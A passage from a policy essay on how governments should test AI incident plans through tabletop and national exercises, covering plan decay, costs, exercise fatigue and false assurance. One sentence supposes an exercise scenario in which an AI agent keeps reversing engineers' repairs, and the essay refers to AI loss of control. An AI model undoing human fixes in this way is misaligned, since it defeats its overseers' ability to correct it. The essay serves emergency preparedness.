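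There is better evidence that plans decay if nobody tests them. During Storm Éowyn in January 2025, thousands of homes lost power in the Labour MP Graeme Downie's constituency in Fife, Scotland. Downie told the Commons that the area's plans for severe weather had never been tested and that many were out of date. Residents of the village of High Valleyfield knew of an almost ten-year-old plan to open the community centre, but the council had forgotten it and did not know who had the keys. A short annual exercise would very likely have revealed these problems. An AI incident plan would probably decay faster, because it depends on named engineers at companies that often reorganise and replace their products.

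Governments could learn more by testing a narrow skill. Suppose 20 departments have the same instructions for reporting an AI incident. Organisers randomly choose ten to hold a tabletop exercise. Three months later, they telephone the duty officer in all 20 without warning, say clearly that the call is a test, and measure how long it takes to reach the right AI specialist. If the ten that had practised took 20 minutes on average and the others took 70, that would be good evidence that the exercise helped. The other ten could then hold it too. The test would be cheap to repeat, but 20 departments is a small sample, and the results would not show how ministers would behave in a real catastrophe.

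### Cost, exercise fatigue and false assurance

Large exercises such as the American national ones, which involve thousands of people, are too expensive for a government to hold every few months on AI alone. Tabletop exercises cost far less, though preparing one takes more time than running it. Two planners working full-time for the ten weeks in the Cabinet Office's sample timetable would spend 100 working days on preparation. Sixteen players and four observers would add 20 working days for a one-day exercise. Most of the saving in later years would come from reusing the scenario with a few changes, which would also make the results easier to compare.

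A sensible schedule would test parts of the plan more often if they go out of date faster. Staff could check the developers' emergency telephone numbers every month, hold a tabletop exercise with senior officials every year, and include AI in a large national exercise every two or three years. The budget should also cover fixing the problems that the exercises reveal. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider dedicated funding for improvements after the current national exercise. Without such funding, an agency that discovers it needs a backup communications system may wait years to buy one.

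Exercise fatigue is likely to be worse for AI than for floods, because organisers would invite the same few specialists every time. The Congressional Research Service has already raised the possibility that large federal exercises duplicate one another. Governments can ease the burden by adding AI to exercises that departments would hold anyway. For instance, a hospital exercise on computer failure could include an AI agent that keeps reversing the engineers' repairs. But organisers who are short of time may drop the AI element first, so at least one exercise a year should focus mainly on AI loss of control.

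A more serious objection is that regular exercises can create false assurance. The same people may solve a familiar problem each time, and ministers may then announce that the country is ready. A legal duty to hold exercises could encourage this, because an agency can meet it with an easy exercise. Outside experts should therefore help choose the scenario, and each exercise should begin by retesting something that went wrong in the previous one.

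Publishing the record of corrections would also help. If an exercise found 12 faults, the government could report a year later how many it had fixed, how many it had retested and how many had failed again, without describing any fault an attacker could exploit. A minister who had to tell Parliament that five of the 12 corrections were overdue would find it harder to present the exercise as proof that the country was prepared.
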